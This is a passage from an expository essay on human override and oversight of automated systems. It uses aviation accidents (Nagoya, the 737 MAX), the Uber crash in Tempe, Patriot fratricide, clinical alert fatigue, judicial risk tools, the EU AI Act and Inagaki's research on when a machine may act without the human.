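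Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by how much mental effort they take. Pausing the machine is at level 1, because the person only has to choose when it should resume. Taking detailed control for a while is at level 2. Changing the data, rules or thresholds the machine uses is at level 3, because the person has to predict what the change will do. At level 4 the person experiments to see what happens, at level 5 they change how the machine will behave in future cases, and at level 6 they intervene in several connected processes at once. Herrmann derived this order from a psychological theory of how people plan and did not test it. Planning plausibly takes effort, but the levels are a poor guide to how hard an intervention is in an emergency, because taking the controls of a diving aircraft is at level 2.

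### Stopping safely

Stopping a machine is safe only if the situation is stable without it. Halting a car in a motorway lane may cause a collision, so when a passenger presses the stop button, the car should usually leave the traffic before it stops. The passenger may also need a way to make the car stop immediately, for instance if it is about to hit someone.

Industrial processes have similar problems. Suppose a control system is redirecting a running pump's flow from tank A to tank B. If it closes A's valve first and an operator freezes the sequence before B's valve opens, the pump pushes against two closed valves and the pressure rises. If it opens B's valve first, a freeze before A's valve closes leaves both open, and the wrong liquid may enter one of the tanks. Stopping the pump as well would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second. In a reactor that generates heat, stopping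 the cooling pump could cause dangerous overheating.

Engineers therefore have to decide, for every step, which state is safe and whether the machine should reach it by finishing the sequence or by going back. The machine needs enough power and working equipment to get there, although some valves have springs that move them to a safe position when the power fails. Afterwards, the operator must be able to see where the sequence stopped, and the machine must not start again just because someone has released the button.

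IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps its power until it stops moving. A controlled stop is often faster. A heavy saw blade may coast for a long time without power, but its motor can brake it in seconds. However, a controlled stop depends on the control system, which may be the part that has failed. A sensible design tries the controlled stop first and cuts the power if the machine has not stopped within a set time, provided that cutting the power is safe.

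### What makes an override sound

Whether people use an override wisely is a separate question, but they can use it well only if it has the following properties:

- The person can reach it from wherever they are when the trouble starts.
- It takes effect quickly enough to prevent the harm.
- The person understands what it does, and can see whether it has worked.
- It does not depend on the part that has failed, such as a sensor or a computer.
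- It lasts until the person ends it.

These sound obvious, but certified airliners have lacked some of them.

### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the co-pilot flying by hand. He accidentally triggered a lever that commands a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The go-around lever was just below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots moved their fingers in the same direction to operate it as they did to reduce thrust. The crew tried to continue the landing.

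An A300 has two surfaces on its tail that control its pitch, the elevator and the stabilizer. The control column moves the elevator. The stabilizer, which has about three times the elevator's area, normally moves to take the load off the elevator, which is called trimming. The autopilot can move both.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the official Japanese account, reconstructs the last 100 seconds from the flight recorders.

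| Seconds after the lever | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust increases, and the aircraft soon rises above its approach path |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which start in go-around mode |
| 15 to 32 | The autopilot moves the stabilizer to its nose-up limit while the co-pilot pushes the column forward |
| 44 | The co-pilot disconnects the autopilots |
| 46 | He tells the captain that he still cannot push the nose down |
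| 52 | A system that protects against stalls adds full thrust, which raises the nose further |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward, but the aircraft climbs |
| 66 | He abandons the landing and adds thrust again |
| 80 | The stall warning sounds, with the nose more than 50 degrees up |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

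A pilot could override the A300's autopilot by pushing the column hard enough, but this disconnected it only from the elevator. The autopilot still controlled the stabilizer and moved it the other way to keep the aircraft climbing. Inagaki describes the pilot's force as a disturbance for the computer to cancel. The harder the co-pilot pushed, the more he hid the problem, because the aircraft kept roughly to its path while the elevator and stabilizer moved further in opposite directions.

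In most modes, a push of more than 15 kg would have disconnected the autopilot. According to the FAA, this did not work in the landing and go-around modes, however hard the pilot pushed. The designers may have made this exception because an accidental bump just before an automatic landing could be dangerous. But the exception removed the protection close to the ground, where a crew has the least time to work out what is happening.

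The co-pilot tried other ways to regain control. Three sounds on the recording were probably him using the trim switch on the column, which did nothing while the autopilot was engaged. The captain told him repeatedly that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but the co-pilot did not manage to get out of that mode. Pressing the button for landing mode had no effect, because the pilot first had to select other modes for both vertical and sideways guidance. The disconnect button was within reach, and it worked when it was pressed 31 seconds after the autopilots came on. By then the stabilizer was at its limit, and disconnecting the autopilots left it there.

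The crew could have moved the stabilizer with a hand-turned wheel in the cockpit, but they did not know the stabilizer's position. The indicators were outside their normal view, and the cockpit was dark. The aircraft also had a sound that warned of stabilizer movement, which Airbus had originally intended to work during automatic flight as well. The Commission explains that Airbus changed this after the British regulator asked for less of the noise during automatic landings. The request concerned only the last moments of a landing, but Airbus silenced the warning whenever the autopilot was in command.

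The pilots' manual described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot, but also warned pilots not to push against an autopilot that was working normally. The Commission thought these statements could confuse a pilot who suspected a fault.

Similar conflicts had occurred in 1985, 1989 and 1991 without a crash. In the 1989 incident, near Helsinki, the captain recovered by using the hand-turned wheel. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode when a pilot pushed with more than 15 kg and the aircraft was above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as recommended rather than mandatory, and China Airlines postponed it until the computers needed repair. The Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the dangerous stabilizer position at Nagoya. The French and American authorities made it compulsory within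 months of the accident.

The Commission pointed out that the problem would remain below 400 feet. It recommended an override that works by force at any altitude and in any phase of flight, and a warning that actively alerts the pilots when the stabilizer approaches an abnormal position.

Crews of two MD-11 airliners also lost control briefly after they moved the controls with the autopilot engaged, according to the NTSB (1999), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. One of these upsets, in 1997, came after the Nagoya accident and injured 13 people. Since April 2006, US rules have required that autopilots on new designs not create a potential hazard when pilots try to override them (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). The rule makes designers responsible for preventing the hazard. Designers of the A300 had assumed that pilots would not push against the autopilot for long, but A300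 crews repeatedly did.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer to lower the nose. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of two sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, could activate it.

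Pilots could immediately stop or reverse this movement with trim switches, which were within easy reach on their control wheels. But according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS lowered the nose again if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilots released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, one sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS moved the stabilizer for ten seconds, the crew moved it back, and about five seconds later MCAS moved it again. The crew stopped this for almost two minutes by extending the flaps. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every movement, but did not fully cancel the last few. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

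Small shortfalls add up quickly when a pilot has to keep correcting software that is acting on a false reading. If the pilot undoes 80% of each trim movement, five movements leave the aircraft as far out of trim as one movement with no correction at all. The software can repeat the movement as long as the false reading persists, so the pilots have to reverse it fully each time while looking for the cause.

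Two cutout switches provided a lasting override by disconnecting the stabilizer's electric motor. A different crew had used them on the aircraft's previous flight. When that crew's captain reconnected the motor, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed. But the switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so a crew that used them while the aircraft was badly out of trim had to correct it with a hand-turned wheel, which can be very hard to move at high speed.

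The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced this problem on 10 March 2019. One of the aircraft's two sensors read 59 degrees higher than the other. The captain partly countered the first MCAS movement and fully countered the second, and the flight data suggest that the crew then used the cutout switches. The nose was still too heavy, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before the crash, the recorder shows two brief movements by the pilots' electric trim, which suggests that they had turned the motor back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

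On earlier 737s, pilots could interrupt automatic nose-down trim by pulling back on the column. This override did not work against MCAS on the 737 MAX. Boeing had disabled it because MCAS had to be able to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling it up.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement, counter it and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but did not simulate the false sensor reading. The real crews also had to deal with a shaking control column that warned of a stall, and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. The NTSB criticised Boeing's assumption more than the pilots, and recommended that manufacturers' assessments account for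 several alerts at once.

The US authorities allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the system:

- MCAS compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so it no longer acts again after the pilots have countered it.
- It cannot move the stabilizer so far that the pilots are unable to control the aircraft with the column alone.
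- The cockpit displays warn pilots when the sensors disagree, and pilots receive revised procedures and simulator training.

The first change makes an override less likely to be necessary, although two sensors can still be wrong in the same way. The second gives the pilots' ordinary response a lasting effect. The third may matter even more, because it protects a crew that has not worked out what is wrong.

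### Designing interfaces for intervention

Users of many machines can only let them run or shut them down. Herrmann argues that when restarting is slow or expensive, people avoid the emergency stop and let a machine continue when they should interrupt it. An intervention interface would give them a middle option. It would show what the machine is doing and which interventions are possible, and let the user start one quickly, see when it begins and ends, and undo its effects.

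It would also let people change only the part that is wrong. If a self-parking car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver could take the wheel, make the car treat the tree as a larger obstacle, or tell it to turn sooner this time. A record of these interventions would show when people keep making the same correction, in which case someone should change the machine's settings.

Little evidence supports these proposals so far. Herrmann found isolated examples, such as the "party" button on a heating system, but no complete intervention interface. Laboratory tests are difficult because people intervene mainly in rare situations that nobody foresaw.

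The most developed example is automatic emergency braking in lorries. Drivers often switch the system off because of false alarms, for instance when a car joins the motorway close in front. Schmidt and Herrmann report that accidents regularly happen because drivers forget to switch it back on. Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, in *From Interaction to Intervention*, suggest replacing the off switch with an override that expires after a limited time. They also suggest that some systems could require two people to start an override but only one to end it. That might suit a control room, but it would be hard to apply in a lorry because the driver is usually alone.

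An override that expires by itself conflicts with the principle that an override should last until the person ends it. Whether it should expire depends on why the person intervened. A driver who disagrees with the braking system at one junction probably wants it back a minute later, and may forget to turn it on again. A pilot who is countering a faulty system needs the override to last, because the fault will still be there when the time runs out.

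Herrmann would also let a machine end an intervention that might lead to danger. The machine would then need evidence of danger from a source other than the part the person is overriding. On the 737 MAX, the false reading that made the pilots intervene also triggered MCAS again.

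## Why people intervene too late, too rarely or wrongly

The co-pilot at Nagoya tried to override his autopilot and could not. In other accidents the override would have worked, but nobody used it in time. People also override machines that are right. Engineers know roughly how often a valve or a sensor fails, and they can treat the person as another component with a measurable failure rate.

The share of a machine's errors that people miss depends partly on how reliable the machine is. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error once every 10 hours and its driver misses 2% of these errors, which gives one accident every 500 hours. The car is then improved so that it makes such an error only once every 1,000 hours. If the driver still missed 2%, there would be one accident every 50,000 hours. But a driver who almost never has to step in may miss far more. At 30%, there is one accident about every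 3,300 hours. The improved car is still safer, but a hundredfold drop in errors has reduced accidents by a factor of less than seven.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Bainbridge described people's attention fading after about half an hour, but even those who are still paying attention may rely on the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Jabbour and colleagues saw it in clinicians when wrong predictions made their treatment decisions worse. Expertise does not fully prevent the bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to it even among highly trained users such as pilots.

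Drivers can also look straight at a hazard and do nothing. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes test-track experiments by Volvo Cars in which drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

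*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on the same 76 people. Part of the "automation" was a safety driver in the back seat. Participants knew that they had to supervise the car and could steer or brake at any time, and their instructions said that the car might not handle objects in the lane. The object came back into view about 60 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at up to 70 km/h. Stopping from that speed takes roughly 25 metres of hard braking, so drivers had a little under two seconds to start braking.

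Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded, and some hit the object without ever touching the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. However, drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing or narrowly avoiding a crash may have influenced their ratings.

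The experiments had no manual-driving group, so they do not show how many drivers would have crashed without automation. In a related experiment, no drivers crashed when the car issued a takeover request before the same event. This suggests that most drivers could respond once they knew they had to, although the request also gave them earlier notice. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study of other hazards, did include manual driving. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with hands-off assistance than when driving themselves.

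### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras.

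| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
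| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control as the wheel turns | Begins to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Each time the software changed its classification of her as she walked across the road, it discarded the record of her movement and treated her as a new object.

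Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. When it did sound an alert, she had a fifth of a second left, far less than anyone needs to respond. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving. The design therefore depended on a person noticing the danger unprompted, yet Uber had done little to check that its operators were watching. It recorded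 them on video but rarely looked at the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

### Too little time or information

An attentive person can still fail for lack of time or information. The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic mode that fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistaken identity is more likely. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of Patriot's 11 engagements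 destroyed friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, and the Tornado did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that its own crew could not see. The Patriot crew launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

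The Patriot crew had few other ways to check the computer's classification. They had not loaded the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Even a conscientious person is likely to repeat a machine's mistake if they see only the machine's evidence.

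Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing, but left the system in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because of the commanders' precaution, making a launcher ready in automatic mode now caused it to fire. The officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor found no missile to hit, locked on to a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

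A general later asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about using the automatic mode in this way. He does not oppose using it against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people could not keep up.

### Why most alarms are false

Patriot crews trusted their system too much, but people who receive many false alarms learn to ignore true ones. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Let $b$ be the base rate, meaning the share of cases that are dangerous. Let $s$ be the share of dangerous cases that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. The chance that an alarm is true is

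$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

Suppose one prescription in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient, and software flags 95% of those. The table shows what happens in 100,000 prescriptions.

| Share of harmless prescriptions flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The software can wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,000 harmless prescriptions if even half of its alarms are to be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the software would usually also miss more harmful prescriptions.

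*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) notes that prescribers override most alerts about drugs that may interact, and *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* puts the figure at up to 90%. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that many alerts in a customised system did not matter for the particular patient, even though most had appropriate content. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that could prevent harm.

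A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are careless. In the first row of the table, a doctor who overrode every alarm would be right 98% of the time and would still let through every harmful prescription. Which alarms people override matters more than how many. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about painkillers that a patient's genes might make riskier. Clinicians overrode 37% of them. The rate was 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and, based on the published counts, only about 4% when the patient had not. Clinicians evidently distinguished between cases, perhaps because they assumed that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would do so again, but the counts do not show whether they were right.

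Alerts are also more effective when they are harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system in which mandatory alerts intercepted 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The hospital assigned these levels by type of problem, so the gap partly reflects how serious the problems were. Still, reminders interrupted people more than 52,000 times and intercepted only 517 prescriptions.

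### Overrides that make the result worse, or better

When there are only two options, overriding a machine corrects its wrong decisions but reverses its right ones. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the cases a person changes. Suppose a machine decides 85 of 100 cases correctly and a person overrides 30. Even if they catch all 15 errors, they also reverse 15 correct decisions, so accuracy stays at 85%. If they choose the 30 cases at random, it falls to about 64%.

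The experimental evidence mostly favours the machine. *Man and machine* (2026), on AI and judicial decisions, describes work by Green and Chen (2019) in which people predicted how defendants would behave. Those given algorithmic advice were more accurate than those without it, but significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews similar experiments and concludes that people usually misjudge when and how to depart from the advice.

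Real courts are harder to assess, because if a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Judges may also have legitimate aims besides accurate prediction. But researchers can compare how judges treat defendants with similar scores. In Kentucky, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was meant to reform bail, but it widened the racial gap in releases and did not increase releases overall. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) attributes part of the wider gap to judges in whiter counties following the tool more closely.

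Virginia's risk-scoring tool would have lengthened sentences for young people if judges had followed it. Judges avoided some of that harm by overriding the tool, but they also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

*Man and machine* reports on research with 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. The others were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. The better judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The sample is small, but it suggests that an average over all judges hides differences that a court could use to decide which judges may override the algorithm more freely.

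### Testing the remedies

Monitoring the driver is the most common remedy in cars. Volvo's reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter still crashed. A camera can detect where someone is looking but not what they expect to happen. Behaviour over a whole drive may reveal more. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of the Volvo participants to look for early signs of a crash. Drivers were at higher risk if they looked at the road too little, kept their gaze unusually fixed on its centre, or reacted slowly to reminders. Because the sample was so small, carmakers need to test these signs on other drivers before relying on them.

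The car also needs to respond sensibly to inattention. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes drivers who describe cars that beep and then switch the assistance off. That may teach drivers to pay attention in future, but it gives control to someone the car has just classified as inattentive.

Training and practice have a mixed record. Sixty of the Volvo drivers had detailed classroom training on the car's limits, but this did not prevent the crashes. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootings to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar errors still occur in tests when events depart from the script. He blames short courses, rote drills and a personnel system that moves operators on before they become proficient. He recommends practice on difficult cases that extend their understanding. Practice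 does help with a familiar task, as Zhang and colleagues found for drivers who received a second takeover request.

Supervisors can also plant test cases to measure how often a person misses errors. Airport security systems, for example, insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Suppose someone checks 100 decisions a day and the machine makes one serious error in 1,000. They will see a real error about every ten days, and it takes about 80 errors to estimate a miss rate of 30% to within 10 percentage points. Collecting that many real errors would take about 800 working days, compared with 40 if supervisors planted two errors a day.

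Planting errors may also improve attention, because people miss rare things more often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. But two planted cases in 100 would still leave errors rare, so the main benefit is probably measurement. The method also fails if people learn to recognise the planted cases, and it is hard to use on a public road.

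If people judge a case before they see the machine's answer, the answer cannot influence their first opinion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs that make people think before accepting advice. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an organisation may struggle to keep them in use. Judging first also takes as long as doing the work without the machine, so it suits a radiologist with a difficult scan much better than a Patriot crew with one minute to decide.

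### What the law asks of the person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

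An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do but sets no standard for how often they must succeed. The Volvo drivers knew the car's limits and could override it at any moment, but 28% of them crashed. The US military's requirement of "positive human control" over automated weapons has a similar problem. Hawley says that nobody has clearly defined it, and that in practice it can mean little more than having somebody at the console.

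A rule of this kind can also determine who takes the blame. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls the person blamed a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, she argues, the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, even if they could not have prevented the failure.

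The Tempe crash only partly supports this argument. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez received three years of supervised probation, while prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car, but the phone records the NTSB examined showed a television programme streaming. According to the NTSB, she could probably have prevented this death. But Uber gave one person a monitoring task that people are known to do badly, and it could have predicted that some operator would eventually fail.

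The F-18 case is a better example of blame falling on the nearest person. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unwarranted, since the crews had acted as they were trained to and the board was judging with hindsight. But the nearest person is not always blamed. After the Tornado shooting, American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew and that nobody had been disciplined.

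There are still good reasons to keep a human responsible. People who must answer for a decision have a reason to question it, and a defendant or patient needs someone who can explain the decision and change it. People also correct some errors that a machine would repeat in every similar case, as the Virginia sentences and the better judges show. But the threat of punishment cannot extend a person's attention span or supply information that never reached them. It is fairer to hold people responsible only for errors they had the time, information and authority to correct, and to make the organisation liable for the rest, as the manufacturer already is while a level 3 car drives itself. The organisation could plant test cases to find out how many of the correctable errors people catch.

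## When a machine may act against or without the human

The operator in Tempe and the drivers on Volvo's test track all had the authority to override the car, but many of them acted too late or not at all. A machine that detects danger could take control without the person's consent, either by doing something the person has failed to do or by blocking something the person is about to do.

### The dispute over final authority

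The principle of human-centred automation, championed by the researchers Charles Billings and David Woods, gives the person final authority at all times. The machine may suggest an action, or carry one out with the person's approval, but it may not go beyond level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. One practical reason, according to Inagaki, is that computers fail. If a computer can take over by itself, the operator may have to do their other work while constantly watching for a wrong takeover.

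Another reason is responsibility, since it seems unfair to blame people for something a machine did against their will. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Aviation law is similar. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett explains that under US rules a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but remains responsible for the outcome of the flight.

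William Rouse, one of the originators of adaptive automation, concluded that a machine must sometimes step in on its own initiative, because someone who badly needs help has little attention left to ask for it or supervise it. If they had enough attention to instruct and monitor the machine, they could probably do the task themselves.

Inagaki has argued since the 1990s that authority should depend on the situation. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012), he and Sheridan also question the argument from responsibility. They argue that if an emergency leaves a person no time to respond, it may be unwise to blame that person for the result merely because he or she had full authority.

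Acting without the human is easiest to justify when the machine completes what the person is trying to do. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, tried to climb away from a mountain after a ground warning. They had forgotten to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki suggests that the computer could have retracted the speed brakes when the pilots applied full thrust, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust with the brakes extended. The pilots would almost certainly have welcomed this, but strict human-centred automation would forbid it.

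### The rejected takeoff

Inagaki tested the principle with a mathematical model of an engine failure during takeoff, summarised in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). Before each takeoff the crew work out a decision speed, V1, which is roughly the highest speed at which the pilot can start braking and still stop on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can safely continue after losing an engine. The pilot should therefore reject the takeoff if the engine fails below V1 and continue if it fails above that speed.

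The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and pull back the throttles. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers 77 metres every second. According to statistics Inagaki cites, pilots reject about one takeoff in 3,000, and about one in 1,000 of those ends with the aircraft running off the runway, or about one overrun in three million takeoffs. In 58% of the overruns, the pilot rejected the takeoff above V1, when the rule is to continue.

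The model makes these assumptions:

- The engine alert may be false.
- The pilot takes time to respond, and the computer is faster.
- The pilot may misjudge whether the alert is true, or be unable to tell. A pilot who cannot tell either trusts the alert or distrusts it, as a fixed policy.
- A wrong or late decision causes a loss that depends on the situation.

Let $L_C$ be the expected loss after an alert if the computer decides, $L_T$ the loss with a pilot who trusts doubtful alerts, and $L_D$ the loss with a pilot who distrusts them.

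| When the alert comes | Order of expected losses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | $L_D < L_T \le L_C$ | The pilot |
| Nearer V1, while the computer could still start braking in time | $L_D < L_T$, with no fixed place for $L_C$ | It depends on the situation |
| So near V1 that neither could start braking in time | $L_C < L_D < L_T$ | The computer |

Far below V1, a short delay does little harm, and the pilot may recognise a false alert that the computer would have acted on. Very near V1, the right decision is to continue, whether or not the engine has failed. If the engine fails just before V1, a pilot may still hesitate or try to stop because there seems to be time.

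In that last phase, the computer may use its authority only to continue the takeoff. Inagaki thought that no pilot would accept a computer that rejected a takeoff the pilot was trying to continue. His result therefore contradicts the claim that humans should always have final authority, but the machine authority it supports is rather cautious.

The proof also shows which loss is smaller but not by how much. In the middle phase, the answer depends on quantities that someone would have to estimate, such as how often alerts are false. Overruns are also so rare that even a large relative improvement would prevent few of them.

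The computer's advantage very near V1 comes from the pilot's confusion, so a better display might remove it. An "engine failure" alert means "stop" below V1 and "continue" above it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. In the model, a display that shows "Go" makes the pilot as good as the computer in the last phase. In an experiment, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999, *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*) found that "Go" or "Abort" messages worked better than the usual caution. But Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when the computer could also take authority.

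Such a message can become wrong almost immediately. "Abort" may be correct just below V1 and dangerous a second later. Inagaki and his colleagues call this "time-fragility" and have proposed a display that would show it. An earlier indication of trouble could also help. *The effect of an advisory system on pilots' go/no-go decision during take-off* describes a prototype that helps pilots judge the aircraft's acceleration throughout the takeoff run, with promising results in a full-flight simulator.

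Inagaki, Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh also had 30 students run a simulated heating plant. Pipes sometimes leaked or broke, and the computer's warnings about which had happened were correct 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group. In one condition only the student could act. In the other, the computer could also send a repair crew or shut the plant down without being told to.

Far fewer accidents happened when the computer could act. The computer also limited fluid loss better in severe faults, even when its information was unreliable. People did better with small faults, especially when the warnings were reliable, and Inagaki concluded that people should keep a role to prevent needless shutdowns. The results fit the view that authority should depend on the situation, but the participants were students running a simplified plant, so the results are weak evidence about trained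 operators in a real one.

### Warning the driver or braking for them

Inagaki and Sheridan's 2012 paper compares a car that warns its driver with one that brakes by itself. The car in front slows sharply and the driver does not brake. Let $d$ be the probability that the computer detects the danger, $b$ the probability that it correctly recognises that the driver is not braking, and $w$ the probability that a warned driver brakes in time. The chance of preventing the accident is then

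$$P_{\text{warning}} = d\,b\,w, \qquad P_{\text{braking}} = d\,b.$$

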